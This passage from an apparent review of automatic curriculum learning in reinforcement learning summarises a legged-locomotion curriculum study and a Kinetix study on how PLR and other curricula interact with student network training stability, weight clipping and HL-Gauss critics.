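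The benchmark is a preprint dated October 30, 2026, and it tests only one learning algorithm, in simulation. Success rates on Go1 and Barkour were still rising at 1 billion steps, so longer training could change the ranking.

In *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a learned evaluator to choose paths across irregular terrain that has no obvious order of difficulty. They report an 18.5% higher success rate than with a handcrafted curriculum on the hardest tasks. Their robot setup and baseline differed from those used to compare the fourteen curricula, so this result does not show how their method would rank among them.

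### When the student stops learning

A curriculum may also look ineffective because the student's network has become harder to train. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in Kinetix in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*. They compared PLR with domain randomization, measuring both the students' returns and what happened inside their networks. Their main experiments ran for 2 billion steps, with five runs per method.

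PLR achieved a higher return on randomly generated levels. The earlier Kinetix result, in which PLR had no significant advantage, was on hand-made levels, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Despite the higher return, PLR's students had larger gradients, internal features that were more alike, and critics that were worse at ranking situations by the return that followed.

Most of these problems were worse on larger levels. The weights grew most in students trained on large levels, and their critics lost the most accuracy in ranking outcomes. PLR also kept giving large levels high replay scores, even though students rarely solved these levels and the levels had low learnability. This resembles the regret stagnation that Beukman and colleagues described, but Obando-Ceron and colleagues do not show that the regret was irreducible. The students may instead have become less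 able to learn from levels that were still solvable.

To test whether the training problems mattered, the researchers changed how the student was trained but kept the same rule for choosing levels. They used weight clipping, which keeps the network's weights within fixed limits, and HL-Gauss, which trains the critic to predict probabilities over a range of possible returns instead of a single number. With PLR, the two changes together improved success rates and returns at every level size. On large levels, weight clipping alone worked about as well as both together.

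The same changes also helped students trained with SFL, ACCEL and domain randomization, so the problem isn't specific to adaptive curricula. The size of the improvement varied between methods. A comparison using only an ordinary PPO student may partly measure how well each curriculum suits that student's weaknesses.

When the researchers extended PLR's training on small levels from 2 billion to 5 billion steps, the ordinary student's return fell while the stabilized student's kept rising, so the gap between them widened. Running more environments in parallel helped the ordinary student up to 2,048, the number Matthews and colleagues had used, but doubling that number brought little further gain.

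In another experiment, students trained with PLR on small levels, then medium, then small again. After returning to small levels, the ordinary student lost much of its gains on medium hand-made levels, while the stabilized student kept more of its gains. Both had the same replay buffer and training schedule, so extra practice on old levels does not explain the difference.

These results suggest that slow progress on large Kinetix levels may have another cause besides the shortage of solvable ones. Obando-Ceron and colleagues say they have not established which change in the network slows learning. They also tested only PPO on Kinetix, so it is unknown whether the same modifications would help the quadrupeds.
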